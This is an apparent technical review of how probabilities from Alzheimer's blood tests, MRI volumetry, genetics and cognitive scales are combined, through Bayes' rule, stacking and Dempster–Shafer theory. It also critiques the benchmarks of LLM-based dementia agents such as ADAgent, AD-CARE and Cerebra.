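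Suppose a second program measures the grey matter on the 72-year-old's MRI and also finds a normal volume. If the aggregator treats this as an independent result with a likelihood ratio of 0.53, her probability drops from 76% to 63%. But both volumes come from the same brain on the same day. Someone whose hippocampus has not shrunk will usually have normal grey matter too, with or without amyloid, so the second measurement adds little.

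The correct likelihood ratio for the second result takes the first as given:

P(second result | first result, D) / P(second result | first result, not D)

If 88% of people with amyloid and a normal hippocampus also had normal grey matter, compared with 95% of people without amyloid, the likelihood ratio would be 0.93, and her probability of having amyloid would fall only to 75%. If the second program merely recalculated the first measurement, the ratio would be 1 and her probability would not change.

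AD-CARE can run four volume programs on one scan. If all four returned normal volumes and the aggregator counted each at 0.53, the probability would fall to about a third, and one MRI would outweigh a much more accurate blood test. Sometimes the measurements themselves overlap. *The role of visual rating and automated brain volumetry in early detection* evaluates an index of shrinkage that includes the hippocampus. An aggregator that received both this index and the hippocampal volume would count part of the same measurement twice.

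Positive results can also share a source of error. Poor kidney function could have raised both of the 72-year-old's p-tau217 results, so the 98% probability calculated by treating them as independent may be too high. When tests that usually err together disagree, one of them may be faulty. If two programs measure the same hippocampus and one measurement is normal while the other shows severe shrinkage, a fault in one program is more likely than an unusual disease.

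Developers can estimate the conditional dependence between two tests only from patients who have had both tests and a reliable check of whether they have the disease. Without such data, the cautious approach is to group results that share a scan, blood sample or likely source of error, and count each group once.

### Genetic risk and double counting

The 72-year-old's APOE ε4 variant belongs in the prior because it affects the probability that she has amyloid before any blood test or scan result is considered. In *P-tau subgroups in AD relate to distinct amyloid production*, 59% of cognitively normal people with amyloid carried ε4, compared with 30% of those without amyloid, a likelihood ratio of 1.94. In Bio-Hermes, the midpoint between the amyloid rates for normal cognition and MCI is 28%. Multiplying the corresponding odds by 1.94 gives a rough probability of 43%, close to the 40% used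 above.

This is only approximate, because the groups in the genetic comparison were about ten years younger than she is and the figures don't separate people with one copy from people with two. But it shows how a prior of about 40% could already account for her genotype. If the aggregator then read "APOE ε4 positive" in her record and applied the ratio again, it would count the same gene twice and raise her final probability from 76% to 86%.

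Including the gene in the prior gives the same result as including it as a separate likelihood ratio, because the order of multiplication doesn't matter. Glenn Shafer, a statistician who worked on the foundations of probability, makes the related point in *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions* that the distinction between old and new evidence "is not handed to us by nature", and the analyst has to draw it. Putting the gene in the prior is practical because researchers publish amyloid rates by age and genotype, so it is easy to include both at once.

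Double counting is hard to spot when a tool has already used the patient's APOE genotype. A risk calculator may take age, sex and APOE status as inputs, and so may a program that classifies brain scans. Some polygenic scores include the APOE region. If the aggregator combines such a score with a prior based on APOE genotype, it counts the same evidence twice, even though the two numbers have different names. Age can be counted twice in the same way. Each tool's output therefore needs to come with a list of its inputs.

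### Separate answers for pathology and stage

The MoCA score has affected the calculation only slightly, by helping to place the 72-year-old among people with normal or slightly impaired cognition, whose amyloid rates informed the prior. Also applying a likelihood ratio for the score would count it twice.

Cognitive scales are weak evidence about pathology once a patient's broad clinical group is known. *Longitudinal validity of PET‐based staging of regional amyloid deposition* found that the correlation between MMSE scores and the spread of amyloid was −0.11 in the normal group, −0.23 in the MCI group and −0.13 in the Alzheimer's group, where −1 would be a perfect inverse correlation. *Applicability of in vivo staging of regional amyloid burden* found that, in cognitively normal people with memory complaints, the extent of amyloid was related to APOE ε4 but not to any of the three main components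 of their test performance.

A MoCA score of 25 rather than 26 should therefore hardly change the estimated chance of amyloid, although it matters for staging. The 72-year-old's report would give a 76% chance of amyloid and, separately, a borderline MoCA score that calls for fuller cognitive testing.

The aggregator can't multiply the probability of amyloid by the probability of MCI to find the chance that the patient has both, because the two are not independent. In the Bio-Hermes study, people with MCI had amyloid more often than people with normal cognition.

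### Learning the weights from past patients

Developers can avoid choosing likelihood ratios by hand if they have enough records. In a method called stacking, they train a second statistical model on the outputs of the first set of tools. A simple version has this form:

log odds of amyloid = b₀ + b₁ × blood result + b₂ × hippocampal volume + …

Training fits all the weights (the b's) together to best predict the known answers, such as amyloid PET results, so it can allow for overlap between measurements. If grey-matter volume adds little to hippocampal volume, the two will share roughly the weight that one of them would have had alone. A more flexible model can also learn that the meaning of a result depends on the patient, for example that a raised p-tau217 level means something different in someone with kidney disease.

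Stacking requires data from many patients who have had all the tests. Ten tools that each give a yes or no result can produce 1,024 combinations, and most will be rare. The conflicting combinations for which clinicians most need guidance are often among the rarest. Developers must also train the second model on patients who were not in the tools' training data. Otherwise, a tool that fits its own training cases too closely will look more accurate than it is and receive too much weight.

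A learned rule also includes the prior from the clinic that supplied its training data. If half the patients there had amyloid and only 10% do in a new clinic, the rule's odds will be nine times too high, even if every test is equally accurate in both places. Developers can correct this by subtracting 2.20, the natural logarithm of 9, from b₀. A new blood test or a different cut-off is harder to correct for and may require retraining.

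Stacking is probably the best of these methods for routine combinations of tests where suitable records exist, because it needs the fewest assumptions about how the tests' errors are related. For unusual patients, or for tools that nobody has tested together, explicit likelihood ratios have the advantage that a doctor can see and challenge each one.

### Dempster–Shafer theory

When a tool's error rates or a suitable prior are unknown, Dempster–Shafer theory can leave part of the evidence uncommitted. For each result, it divides a total of 1, called mass, among sets of possibilities. A blood test might put 0.8 on "amyloid" and 0.2 on "amyloid or no amyloid", which leaves that 0.2 uncommitted. A normal scan might put 0.3 on "no amyloid" and leave 0.7 uncommitted.

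Dempster's rule combines the two by multiplying every pair of masses and assigning each product to whatever both statements allow:

- Amyloid receives 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.
- No amyloid receives 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06.
- "Don't know" receives 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14.
- The contradictory pair, "amyloid" and "no amyloid", has a product of 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24.

The rule discards the contradictory 0.24 and rescales the remaining mass to add up to 1. This leaves 0.74 on amyloid, 0.08 on no amyloid and 0.18 on "don't know". Support for amyloid is therefore a range, from 74% to 92%. The lower figure, called belief, is the mass that directly supports amyloid, and the upper figure, called plausibility, adds the "don't know" mass, which doesn't contradict amyloid.

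Lotfi Zadeh, a computer scientist, objected to the step in Dempster's rule that discards contradictions. *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example*, by Dezert, Tchamova and Han, gives a version of his example in which two doctors disagree. One doctor puts 0.9 on meningitis and 0.1 on a brain tumour, and rules out concussion. The other puts 0.9 on concussion and 0.1 on a tumour, and rules out meningitis. The tumour is the only diagnosis both consider possible, and multiplying their values for it gives 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The other 0.99 is contradictory, so the rule discards it and rescales 0.01 to 1. The rule therefore diagnoses a brain tumour with certainty, although both doctors thought it unlikely.

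In *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, written in the 1980s, Zadeh and Ralescu (2013) imagined a table with a row for each patient and a column for each source. They proposed combining two sources only if some such table would produce both sets of figures without a contradiction in any row. No table could do that for the two doctors. In *Can Evidence Be Combined in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, from the same period, Yen (2013) replied with another way of setting up the table, under which the restriction doesn't affect Dempster's rule.

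Other replies defend the answer itself. Bílková, Frittella and colleagues (2022), in *Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic*, note that the answer would be correct if both doctors were infallible. If a concussion specialist had ruled out concussion for certain and a meningitis specialist had ruled out meningitis, only the tumour would remain. But doctors and diagnostic tests are fallible. Bílková and colleagues also show that replacing each zero with 0.0001 still gives the tumour 98%.

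That number is very sensitive to the value that replaces zero. If each doctor assigns 1% to the other's preferred diagnosis, taken equally from the other two diagnoses, the probability of a tumour falls to about a third. At 5%, it falls to 6%. Most of the paradox comes from treating "very unlikely" as "impossible". Bayes' rule has the same weakness, because no later evidence can raise a probability of zero.

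In a 2005 reply, Haenni blames the way Zadeh set up the problem. R Project's *Zadeh Example* follows him by modelling each doctor as never having considered the other's main diagnosis. Dempster's rule then gives meningitis and concussion 49.5% each and the tumour 1%. *DSmT* objects that Haenni solved a modified problem and left the original one open. That is true, but a doctor using an aggregator would want to know which version applies, because a program that analyses the hippocampus and never mentions Lewy body disease has not ruled it out.

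Another remedy is to discount each source before combining them. *Medical Image Segmentation with Belief Function Theory and Deep Learning* (2023) gives the standard formula, which multiplies the source's masses by its reliability and moves the remainder to "don't know". With both doctors at 90% reliability, belief in the tumour drops from 100% to 13%. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* argues that discounting doesn't fix the rule itself when conflict remains high. Researchers have also proposed rules that keep the conflict in the answer, and *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* compares several of them on Zadeh's example. The first three rows below come from that comparison.

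| Method | Tumour | Meningitis | Concussion | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Yager | 1% | 0% | 0% | 99%, among all three |
| Dubois–Prade | 1% | 0% | 0% | 99%, including 81% on "meningitis or concussion" |
| Dempster, with both doctors 90% reliable | 13% | 41% | 41% | 5% |
| Averaging | 10% | 45% | 45% | 0% |

Dezert and colleagues tested Dempster's rule with a simulated electronic circuit in which the currents through three lights represented the three diagnoses. With both sources connected, the currents matched the average of the two sources. This is weak evidence against the rule. Currents from two branches of a circuit add together, so the design more or less guaranteed an average, and the result doesn't show that medical opinions should combine the same way.

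Their stronger argument is that Dempster's rule gives a different answer from Bayes' rule whenever the prior is informative. For the 72-year-old, Dempster's rule combines the separate probabilities of 86% and 26% into 68%, but the correct answer is 76%. Both probabilities already include the 40% prior, so the rule counts it twice.

Shafer allows the rule only for "entirely distinct bodies of evidence", which excludes two probabilities built on one prior. Conditional dependence is also a problem for Bayesian calculations. Shafer adds in *MathTheoryofEvidence turns 40* that they need the same kind of judgement about independence, and that the analyst has to make it because it can't be derived from the mathematics.

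Bayes' rule is the better choice for Alzheimer's tests with published error rates, because Dempster–Shafer theory would leave out a useful prior and require masses that aren't in the published studies. Dempster–Shafer theory is more useful for a new tool that nobody has properly validated, where most of the mass should stay on "don't know". The amount of contradictory mass is also worth reporting, because 0.24, as in the first example, is an ordinary disagreement, while 0.99 suggests that at least one source is wrong or addresses a different question.

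### When to act and when to test again

A probability of 76% doesn't determine what the doctor should do. That also depends on the costs of the two possible errors. Suppose that an action has a benefit B for a patient with amyloid and does harm H to a patient without it. The action is worthwhile on average when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, which means when

p > H / (B + H)

Referring the 72-year-old to a memory clinic does little harm if she turns out not to have amyloid. If the harm is one-ninth of the benefit, the threshold is 10%, and the doctor should refer her. An antibody drug can cause bleeding in the brain and would not help someone without amyloid. If the harm is four times the benefit, the threshold is 80%, and her 76% probability is too low to justify the drug. These ratios are invented, and patients may reasonably disagree about them, but they show why a single cut-off for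 "diagnosed" can't suit every decision.

Another test is valuable if it could change the decision. Suppose the doctor orders the approved spinal fluid test that matched 88% of positive amyloid PET scans and 93% of negative ones. If we treat PET as the truth and assume that the new test's errors are independent of the earlier tests' errors, the 72-year-old has a 69% chance of a positive result, which would raise her probability to 98%, and a 31% chance of a negative result, which would lower it to 29%. These probabilities are on opposite sides of the 80% threshold, so whether she should have the drug would depend on the result.

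The value of the test can be calculated in the same units as the benefit of treatment. The doctor would treat none of 100 patients like her without the test, but would use it to treat the 69 who test positive, of whom about 67 have amyloid and 2 do not. Each patient treated correctly gains one unit and each patient treated wrongly loses four, so the net gain is about 60 units per 100 patients, or 0.6 per patient. The lumbar puncture is worthwhile if its cost, discomfort and risk total less than 0.6 units.

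If they come to 0.05 units, the same calculation shows that testing is best when the probability is between about 28% and 96%. Below that range, the doctor should neither test nor treat for this purpose. Above it, treating without the extra test would be better on average. Within it, the most useful output from an aggregator is a request for the test, and a firm diagnosis would be premature.

The spinal fluid test has no value for the referral decision, because either result would leave her probability (98% or 29%) above the 10% threshold. For the drug decision, a second volume from the same MRI has a little value. On the grey-matter figures used earlier, there is about a 90% chance that it would also be normal, which would leave her at 75%. A shrunken volume would raise her to 88%, past the drug threshold, but this is unlikely enough that the gain averages only about 0.04 units per patient,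 compared with 0.6 for the spinal fluid test.

The best next test also depends on which question remains open. A lumbar puncture could largely settle whether the 72-year-old has amyloid, but it would not clarify her clinical stage. Determining her stage requires a fuller assessment of her memory and thinking, which would be worth doing even if her amyloid status were already certain.

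## How do existing agents combine tool outputs?

The dementia agents ADAgent, AD-CARE and Cerebra all have published designs and test results. In each, a language model combines the tools' results without using likelihood ratios or a separate statistical model trained to combine them. Cerebra comes closest to a fixed method, because its prompt gives the language model rules and a range that its answer must stay within. All three used language models from 2024 and 2025, which newer models have since surpassed.

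### ADAgent: five classifiers and one verdict

ADAgent reads only MRI and FDG-PET scans. A doctor uploads one or both and asks a question. The language model GPT-4o determines whether the question is about the patient's current diagnosis or future decline, then calls one of four tools. If the doctor uploads both scans and asks for a diagnosis, the tool runs five image classifiers. Each classifier returns a probability for normal cognition, for mild cognitive impairment and for Alzheimer's disease. GPT-4o then reads all fifteen probabilities and writes the diagnosis.

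*ADAgent* gives an example in which four classifiers favour Alzheimer's disease and one favours normal cognition. The last column below comes from the paper's benchmark and was not part of the tool's output.

| Classifier | Normal | MCI | Alzheimer's | Accuracy across the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCAD | 0.0% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 54.8% |
| CMViM | 0.0% | 2.9% | 97.1% | 61.7% |
| nnMamba | 0.1% | 7.2% | 92.8% | 52.7% |
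| MedicalNet | 0.9% | 14.2% | 84.9% | 57.1% |
| ResNet50 | 59.0% | 37.1% | 3.9% | 56.7% |

GPT-4o went with the majority and dismissed ResNet50's result as inconsistent with the others, which only restates the disagreement.

The benchmark accuracies are a reason for more caution. MCAD gave Alzheimer's disease a probability of 99.9%, but it was wrong for nearly half of the patients in the benchmark, so its probabilities may be far too extreme. ResNet50 was more accurate overall than MCAD or nnMamba, which were both in the majority. The five classifiers also used the same two scans, so four matching answers are much weaker evidence than matching results from four independent tests.

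The verdict may still be right, but the example can't show that the language model adds anything, because a vote favors Alzheimer's disease by four to one and averaging gives it a probability of 76%.

The benchmark is more informative. It used ADNI data, and the developers ran each experiment three times. These are the accuracies:

| Task | ADAgent | Averaging | Voting | Best single classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
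| Diagnosis from MRI and PET | 64.4% | 59.3% | 57.5% | 61.7% |
| Diagnosis from MRI alone | 54.3% | 51.9% | 53.6% | 53.6% |
| Diagnosis from PET alone | 59.4% | 58.2% | 58.2% | 55.0% |
| Progression from MCI within three years | 82.2% | 77.0% | 76.3% | 81.5% |

With both scans, averaging and voting did worse than CMViM alone, because they gave the weaker classifiers as much influence as the best one. GPT-4o outperformed CMViM by 2.7 percentage points and averaging by 5.1.

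GPT-4o's 5.1-point lead over averaging probably came almost entirely from patients on whom the classifiers disagreed, so it is indirect evidence of how well GPT-4o handles conflicts. When all five classifiers rank the same diagnosis first, averaging and voting must both choose it, and GPT-4o would have little reason to choose another. If the classifiers disagreed on half of the patients, GPT-4o was about ten points more accurate than averaging on those patients. But the classifiers all read the same images, so the result doesn't show how GPT-4o would handle conflicts between different kinds of tests, such as a positive blood test and a normal scan.

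The table that compares ADAgent with averaging and voting lists its accuracy on PET alone as 64.4%, which looks like a copying error. All four figures in that entry are identical to those for MRI and PET together, and the paper's main results table gives 59.4% for PET alone. Using 59.4% reduces ADAgent's lead over averaging from 6.2 points to 1.2, well within the standard deviation of 3.4 points across the three runs.

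ADAgent's result on predicting which people with MCI would develop Alzheimer's dementia within 36 months is also weaker than it looks. The paper's figures for the five classifiers, averaging and voting all fit a test set of 45 people, of whom 11 progressed. If so, ADAgent gave one more correct answer than CMViM in 135 attempts. Its reported sensitivity is 54.5%, twice the 27.3% for averaging, which would be a real advantage for finding people who will decline. However, ADAgent's sensitivity and specificity imply an accuracy of 84.4% on such a test set, while the paper reports 82.2%, so at least one of these figures is probably wrong.

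Averaging and voting are also weak baselines. A stacked model trained on the classifiers' outputs could have learned to rely more on CMViM and less on nnMamba, but the developers didn't test one. It is therefore unclear whether a language model combines the five sets of probabilities better than a simple regression would.

### AD-CARE: measurements, guidelines and example cases

AD-CARE's six tools, by contrast, mostly return measurements, and its aggregator has to work out what they mean for the diagnosis. Four measure brain volumes on a single MRI, one calculates a polygenic score, and one is a generative model that forecasts the patient's MRI over the next 6 to 18 months.

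Only the genetic tool's listed outputs include a percentile and a confidence interval. To interpret a volume in millilitres, the aggregator would have to adjust for the patient's age and head size. The whole-brain tool also measures the space inside the skull, which would make the head-size adjustment possible, but the published description doesn't include that step.

The aggregator then has to reconcile these outputs with the data the doctor typed in, using the guidelines and example cases. Hou and colleagues don't state a rule in their article for which result should prevail, and they leave the wording of the prompts to a supplementary file. The guidelines can supply only some of the missing rules, because the 2024 criteria leave conflicts between two accurate biomarkers to the doctor's judgement.

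Hou and colleagues tested AD-CARE on 10,303 cases from four public cohorts and two Chinese hospitals. It matched the clinicians' recorded diagnosis in 84.9% of cases. Its accuracy was 4.2% to 13.7% higher, in relative terms, than that of the comparison language models, and varied less between racial groups and between age groups.

Accuracy ranged from 80.4% in ADNI to 98.8% in OASIS, and the mix of patients probably explains much of the difference. In ADNI, which supplied half of all the cases, 45% of people had mild cognitive impairment (MCI). None of the 822 OASIS cases had MCI, so the agent never had to recognise this intermediate category. Because 86% of the OASIS cases were cognitively normal, labelling everyone normal would have been 86% accurate.

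Hou and colleagues counted repeat visits by the same person as independent cases, so the confidence interval for their 84.9% result (84.2% to 85.6%) is probably too narrow. They argue that this leaks no information into the test because they trained no models for it. But the tool that forecasts MRI scans was trained on ADNI and OASIS scans taken over several years, which may have included later scans of people in the test. That could have made its forecasts for those people unusually accurate. The article doesn't show how much the forecasts affected the diagnoses.

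The team also ran AD-CARE on eight backbones, using the ADNI cases. Four of them show the pattern:

| Backbone | Accuracy alone | Accuracy within AD-CARE |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 68.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o | 69.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen-max | 73.1% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 77.2% | 79.5% |

All eight backbones scored between 78.7% and 80.4% within AD-CARE, although the most expensive cost 25 times as much to run as the cheapest. This is good news for hospitals with small budgets, but it is less clear why the scores were so close. The guidelines and example cases may lead different models to apply much the same rule. Or all eight may have reached a limit set by the information in the records and errors in the recorded diagnoses, in which case a better aggregator couldn't score much higher. The comparison changes the tools, guidelines and examples together, so it doesn't show which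 helped.

Backbones with similar accuracy can still disagree about individual patients. Two backbones that are each wrong in 20% of cases could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 40% of patients, depending on how much their errors overlap. If the overlap is small, a hospital that switched to a cheaper backbone would keep its average accuracy but change the diagnosis for many patients.

### Cerebra: a debate with a fixed range

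*A Multidisciplinary AI Board for Multimodal Dementia Characterization and Risk Assessment* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Cerebra, which uses ordinary hospital data to estimate the risk of dementia of any kind, with Alzheimer's disease as one subtype. Cerebra has one model for structured records, such as diagnosis codes, medicines and laboratory results, another for doctors' notes, and a third for images. The images are brain MRI scans at most of the sites that have them and retinal scans at another. Each model has learned from past patients and returns a risk score between 0 and 1 with the evidence behind it.

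The aggregator, which ran on GPT-4o or the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, then combines the three scores in two stages. It first writes an argument for the source with the highest score. The prompt for this stage includes an instruction to make a strong case and a statement that only 2% to 8% of patients have dementia. In the second stage, the aggregator takes the side of the other two sources, weighs the first argument against their evidence, and proposes a final score, which must lie between the lowest and highest of the three.

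The second prompt also defines strong evidence as a record of memory loss, other symptoms that suggest dementia, or shrinkage in brain regions that dementia typically affects. Diabetes, high blood pressure, smoking and a brain volume slightly below average don't count. The final score should be close to the highest of the three if the evidence is strong, close to the lowest if there isn't enough evidence, and the average of the three in other cases.

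Suppose the notes give a patient a risk of 0.30, the structured records give 0.12 and the MRI gives 0.05. If the notes describe worsening memory, the final score should be near 0.30. If they mention only diabetes and smoking, it should be near 0.05. If the evidence falls between these cases, it should be 0.16.

These instructions are more explicit than anything in the published descriptions of ADAgent and AD-CARE, and a doctor can read and object to them. The range also prevents the language model from outputting a risk that none of the trained models supports. The further apart the three scores are, the more the language model can change the result, so its judgement matters most for patients with conflicting evidence.

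Keeping the combined risk within the range of the sources' estimates can make it too low when the sources agree. Suppose that 5% of similar patients develop dementia, and two independent sources each put one patient's risk at 20%. Bayes' rule combines them into a risk of 54%, because each source adds evidence that the other lacks, but Cerebra couldn't go above 20%. Its sources are not fully independent (Liu and colleagues found moderate correlations between their scores), so the correct risk would be below 54%, but probably still above 20%. A patient with two moderately high estimates could therefore rank below a patient with one very high estimate, even if the first patient's true risk is higher.

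The prompts also cause some evidence to be counted twice. The three models were trained on patients among whom dementia was rare, so their scores should already reflect its rarity. Requiring a strong case because dementia is rare counts that rarity again. Similarly, a mention of memory loss may already have raised the score from the notes, and the aggregator then uses the same mention to move the final score towards the score from the notes. The upper limit keeps this second error from growing very large.

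Another part of the prompt can override the definition of strong evidence. Cerebra keeps a "medical notebook" of lessons from earlier mistakes, and under the prompt the aggregator must move the score close to the top of the range if any relevant entry suggests a higher risk. The instructions for writing these entries use diabetes as an example of a factor that raises risk, so an entry like that could move a patient's score close to the top on evidence that the aggregator's prompt classes as weak. The prompt gives the notebook "significant weight" but has no rule for when it contradicts the other rules.

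The notebook improved the results slightly. GPT-4o wrote the entries from cases that Cerebra had got wrong, as a stand-in for feedback from doctors. Six entries raised Cerebra's AUROC for predicting dementia from 0.746 to 0.760, and further entries raised it to 0.763 at most. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops dementia has a higher risk score than one who doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5.

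Liu and colleagues compared Cerebra with its own single-source models at several hospital systems. These are the AUROCs for people at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, who had no earlier diagnosis of cognitive impairment:

| Forecast | Cerebra | Best single source |
|---|---|---|
| Dementia within one year | 0.751 | 0.719 |
| Dementia within two years | 0.755 | 0.719 |
| Dementia within three years | 0.801 | 0.735 |

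The gain was smaller for people who already had MCI. Cerebra scored 0.699 in predicting dementia within three years, compared with 0.668 for the structured records alone. In identifying existing dementia, it scored 0.846 at NYU Langone, about four points above the best single source. The gain at the other three sites was one to three points.

Cerebra's results were more mixed on the area under the precision–recall curve, which depends heavily on how many of the highest-scoring patients have or develop dementia. This matters to a clinic that can refer only a few people. For one-year forecasts, Cerebra scored slightly lower than the best single source (0.087 compared with 0.095), but it scored higher at two and three years. For existing dementia, it scored slightly lower at two of the four sites.

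Much of Cerebra's accuracy comes from the trained models rather than the language model. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and MedGemma (a small medical model from Google) read the same kinds of patient data directly and scored between 0.548 and 0.701 for identifying existing dementia. The best single trained model scored about 0.80 before any debate.

The debate itself seems to help. For three-year forecasts, it did better than taking the lowest, highest or average score, or holding a discussion in which each source had an equal turn. These comparisons are more demanding than ADAgent's because the equal-turn discussion also used a language model. But Liu and colleagues didn't compare the debate with a stacked model either, although they had tens of thousands of patient records to train one on.

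### MedOrch: one attempt or the best of five

*MedOrch* (2025) describes a general medical system in which a language model reasons with tools, and tests it on Alzheimer's diagnosis using ADNI data. The system classified patients as normal, MCI or Alzheimer's disease with 93.3% accuracy. This isn't directly comparable with AD-CARE's 80.4% on ADNI, because the two teams selected their cases differently.

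MedOrch was much less accurate at predicting how patients would progress. Its headline accuracy of 50.4% is for the best of five separate attempts at each case. With a single attempt, GPT-4o's reported scores were 36% to 39%. A clinic would get the higher figure only if it could pick out the best attempt without knowing what later happened to the patient. The gap also shows that repeated runs on the same evidence often gave different answers.

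### What the aggregators don't know about their tools

The three dementia agents differ most in the evidence that reaches the aggregator:

| | ADAgent | AD-CARE | Cerebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the aggregator reads | Probabilities from image classifiers | Brain volumes, genetic risk, cognitive scores, laboratory results, guidelines and example cases | Three risk scores, their supporting evidence and the notebook |
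| Information about each tool's errors | None | A confidence interval for genetic risk | None in the published prompts |
| Rule for weighing results | None | None stated in the article | Written definitions of strong and weak evidence, and a limited range |
| Separate accuracy for conflicting cases | No | No | No |

Only AD-CARE could be expected to detect the conflict between the 72-year-old's blood test and her MRI. ADAgent cannot read blood tests. Cerebra reads routine laboratory results but apparently not p-tau217, which Liu and colleagues list among the evidence they would like to add. The benchmark results for ADAgent and Cerebra therefore provide little evidence about how a language model weighs a biomarker against a scan.

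None of the three aggregators receives the error rates it would need to calculate a likelihood ratio, though some of these rates would be easy to supply. ADAgent measured the accuracy, sensitivity and specificity of every classifier and could have included those figures with each classifier's output. Supplying error rates for AD-CARE would take more work, because a volume in millilitres has no error rate until someone chooses a cut-off and a condition to detect. Published studies could provide error rates for hippocampal volume and for many p-tau217 tests.

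The last row of the table matters most for judging these agents, because agents with the same overall accuracy can differ widely in their accuracy on conflicting results. AD-CARE's overall accuracy on ADNI is 80.4%. Suppose that results conflict in one-fifth of those cases. If the agent is right in 90% of the other cases, it is right in only 42% of the conflicting ones and would be dangerous to rely on when tests disagree. If it is right in 80% of the other cases, it is right in 82% of the conflicting ones, so it would be about as accurate when tests disagree as when they agree.

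Hou and colleagues break down their results by cohort, race, age and backbone, and Liu and colleagues by site, sex, type of dementia and missing source. Breaking the results down by whether the tool outputs conflict would require no new patients. Cerebra's cases could be sorted by the gap between the highest and lowest risk scores, and ADAgent's patients could be split by whether all five classifiers agreed.

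## What does diagnostic accuracy leave unmeasured?

Hou and colleagues measured AD-CARE's 84.9% accuracy against diagnoses that the cohorts' own clinicians had based partly on cognitive scales. The agent also reads cognitive and functional scores, so it can achieve high accuracy by relying on them, regardless of how it interprets the blood test and the scan.

### Labels that come from the scales

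ADNI (2016) set out the cut-offs below in the protocol for the cohort's third phase. In the Logical Memory test, people retell a short story half an hour after hearing it. The cut-offs shown for that test are for people with at least 16 years of education. The last row comes from AD-CARE's test cases.

| | Normal | MCI | Mild Alzheimer's dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMSE | 24–30 | 24–30 | 20–24 |
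| Logical Memory (maximum 25) | 9 or more | Below 11 | 8 or less |
| CDR | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 or 1 |
| Mean CDR in AD-CARE's ADNI cases | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.94 |

Doctors also judge how well each person manages daily life, and they use MRI to exclude people with strokes or other visible damage. But they do not use amyloid, tau or hippocampal size to choose the group. ADNI's *Diagnostic Cohorts* web page lists the same three scales and the clinicians' judgement as the basis for the diagnosis.

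The MMSE ranges for normal cognition and MCI are identical, and the Logical Memory ranges overlap. Thomas, Eppig and colleagues (2019) point out in *Artificially low mild cognitive impairment to normal reversion rate* that only the CDR cleanly separates the two groups. Of the 788 ADNI participants with MCI in their study, clinicians had rediagnosed 24 (3%) as normal one year after the first assessment. Another 148 now had normal Logical Memory scores but kept their MCI diagnosis, apparently because of the CDR. If the clinicians had applied the memory cut-off, they would have rediagnosed 21.8% as normal.

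Those 148 people resembled the normal group in their spinal fluid results and in how often they carried APOE ε4. The CDR may still have detected a real difference, because they later developed dementia at about six times the normal group's rate (with a margin of error from 2 to 17 times).

The National Alzheimer's Coordinating Center (NACC), which pools records from American research centres, supplied another 1,972 of AD-CARE's cases. In *Form D1* (2015), NACC defines normal cognition as "global CDR=0 and/or neuropsychological testing within normal range". It also tells clinicians not to record Alzheimer's disease in people who have positive biomarkers but no symptoms. In the 2025 version, NACC asks clinicians to name the patient's syndrome "ideally without reference to biomarker data", and to note when they use biomarkers.

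A rule that read only the CDR would match roughly 80% or more of the ADNI labels, compared with 80.4% for AD-CARE. The rule would apply the usual cut-points from NACC's guide for researchers, which are 0 for normal cognition, 0.5 for MCI and 1 or more for dementia. This is a rough estimate based on the means and standard deviations that Hou and colleagues report for each group.

The OASIS cohort shows this even more clearly. Every normal participant there had a CDR of 0, and the figures for the Alzheimer's group are possible only if everyone in it scored 0.5 or 1. A rule that diagnosed Alzheimer's disease whenever the score was above 0 would therefore be right every time, compared with 98.8% for AD-CARE. The comparison is slightly unfair to the agent, because the rule works only for someone who knows that the OASIS cases included no MCI. Even so, the agent's best result is almost no evidence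 of how it handles an MRI.

The labels describe stage, so they should depend on cognitive scales, but they can't show whether an agent uses biomarkers sensibly. ADNI's clinicians would label the 72-year-old normal or MCI, depending mainly on her CDR, and her positive p-tau217 result would not matter. An agent could therefore ignore the blood test without lowering its score, but it would be marked wrong if it followed the biological definition and answered "Alzheimer's disease."

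Researchers call this problem incorporation bias because the test under study is also part of the standard used to judge it. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that this bias inflates measured sensitivity and specificity, and often arises when the standard is a clinician's judgement. *The MemClin project*, a study of memory clinics in Stockholm, reports that clinicians there used spinal fluid biomarkers in about 40% of diagnoses. An agent that read those biomarkers would get undeserved credit for them, just as an agent in ADNI does for the CDR.

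### References that don't depend on the scales

A fairer test would score pathology and stage separately, each against a reference that the agent hasn't seen. Amyloid PET is the obvious reference for pathology. ADNI schedules a scan every two years, so a developer could give the agent a patient's blood test, MRI, genotype and cognitive scores, withhold the PET result, and ask how likely it is to be positive. According to ADNI's protocol, cognitive measures lack the sensitivity and specificity to detect Alzheimer's pathology, so an agent that relied on them would do badly.

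PET misses sparse plaques, and it is also less independent of the blood tests than it looks, because researchers often choose a blood test's cut-off by comparing it with PET. *Molecular and statistical weaknesses of the p-tau217/Aβ1−42 plasma ratio for alzheimer's diagnosis* (2026) describes a circular process in which one imperfect test is used to validate another. If both tests tend to err on the same patients, an agent that copies the blood test's result will look more accurate than it is.

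Autopsy comes closest to settling which diseases a person had, including LATE. But few patients have one, and those who do are older and sicker than most people in a memory clinic. Under ADNI's protocol, people with dementia come to the clinic for about two years, and after that staff only telephone them once a year, so the brain may have changed a good deal between the last blood test and the autopsy.

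Determining stage requires clinical judgement. The best option is probably a panel of clinicians who re-diagnose each patient from the history and a full set of memory tests, without seeing the scores that the agent will read. The MemClin researchers suggest re-diagnosing patients for specific studies. The panel also must not see any biomarker under test, and *Optimizing the use of expert panel reference diagnoses in diagnostic studies* raises the risk of this happening in dementia research in particular.

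### How an average hides the hard cases

Even with better labels, an overall score can hide poor results on conflicting cases. If 15% of cases have conflicting results and accuracy on them falls from 85% to 55%, the overall score falls by only 4.5 points (15% of 30). A reader could easily attribute that drop to a harder mix of patients.

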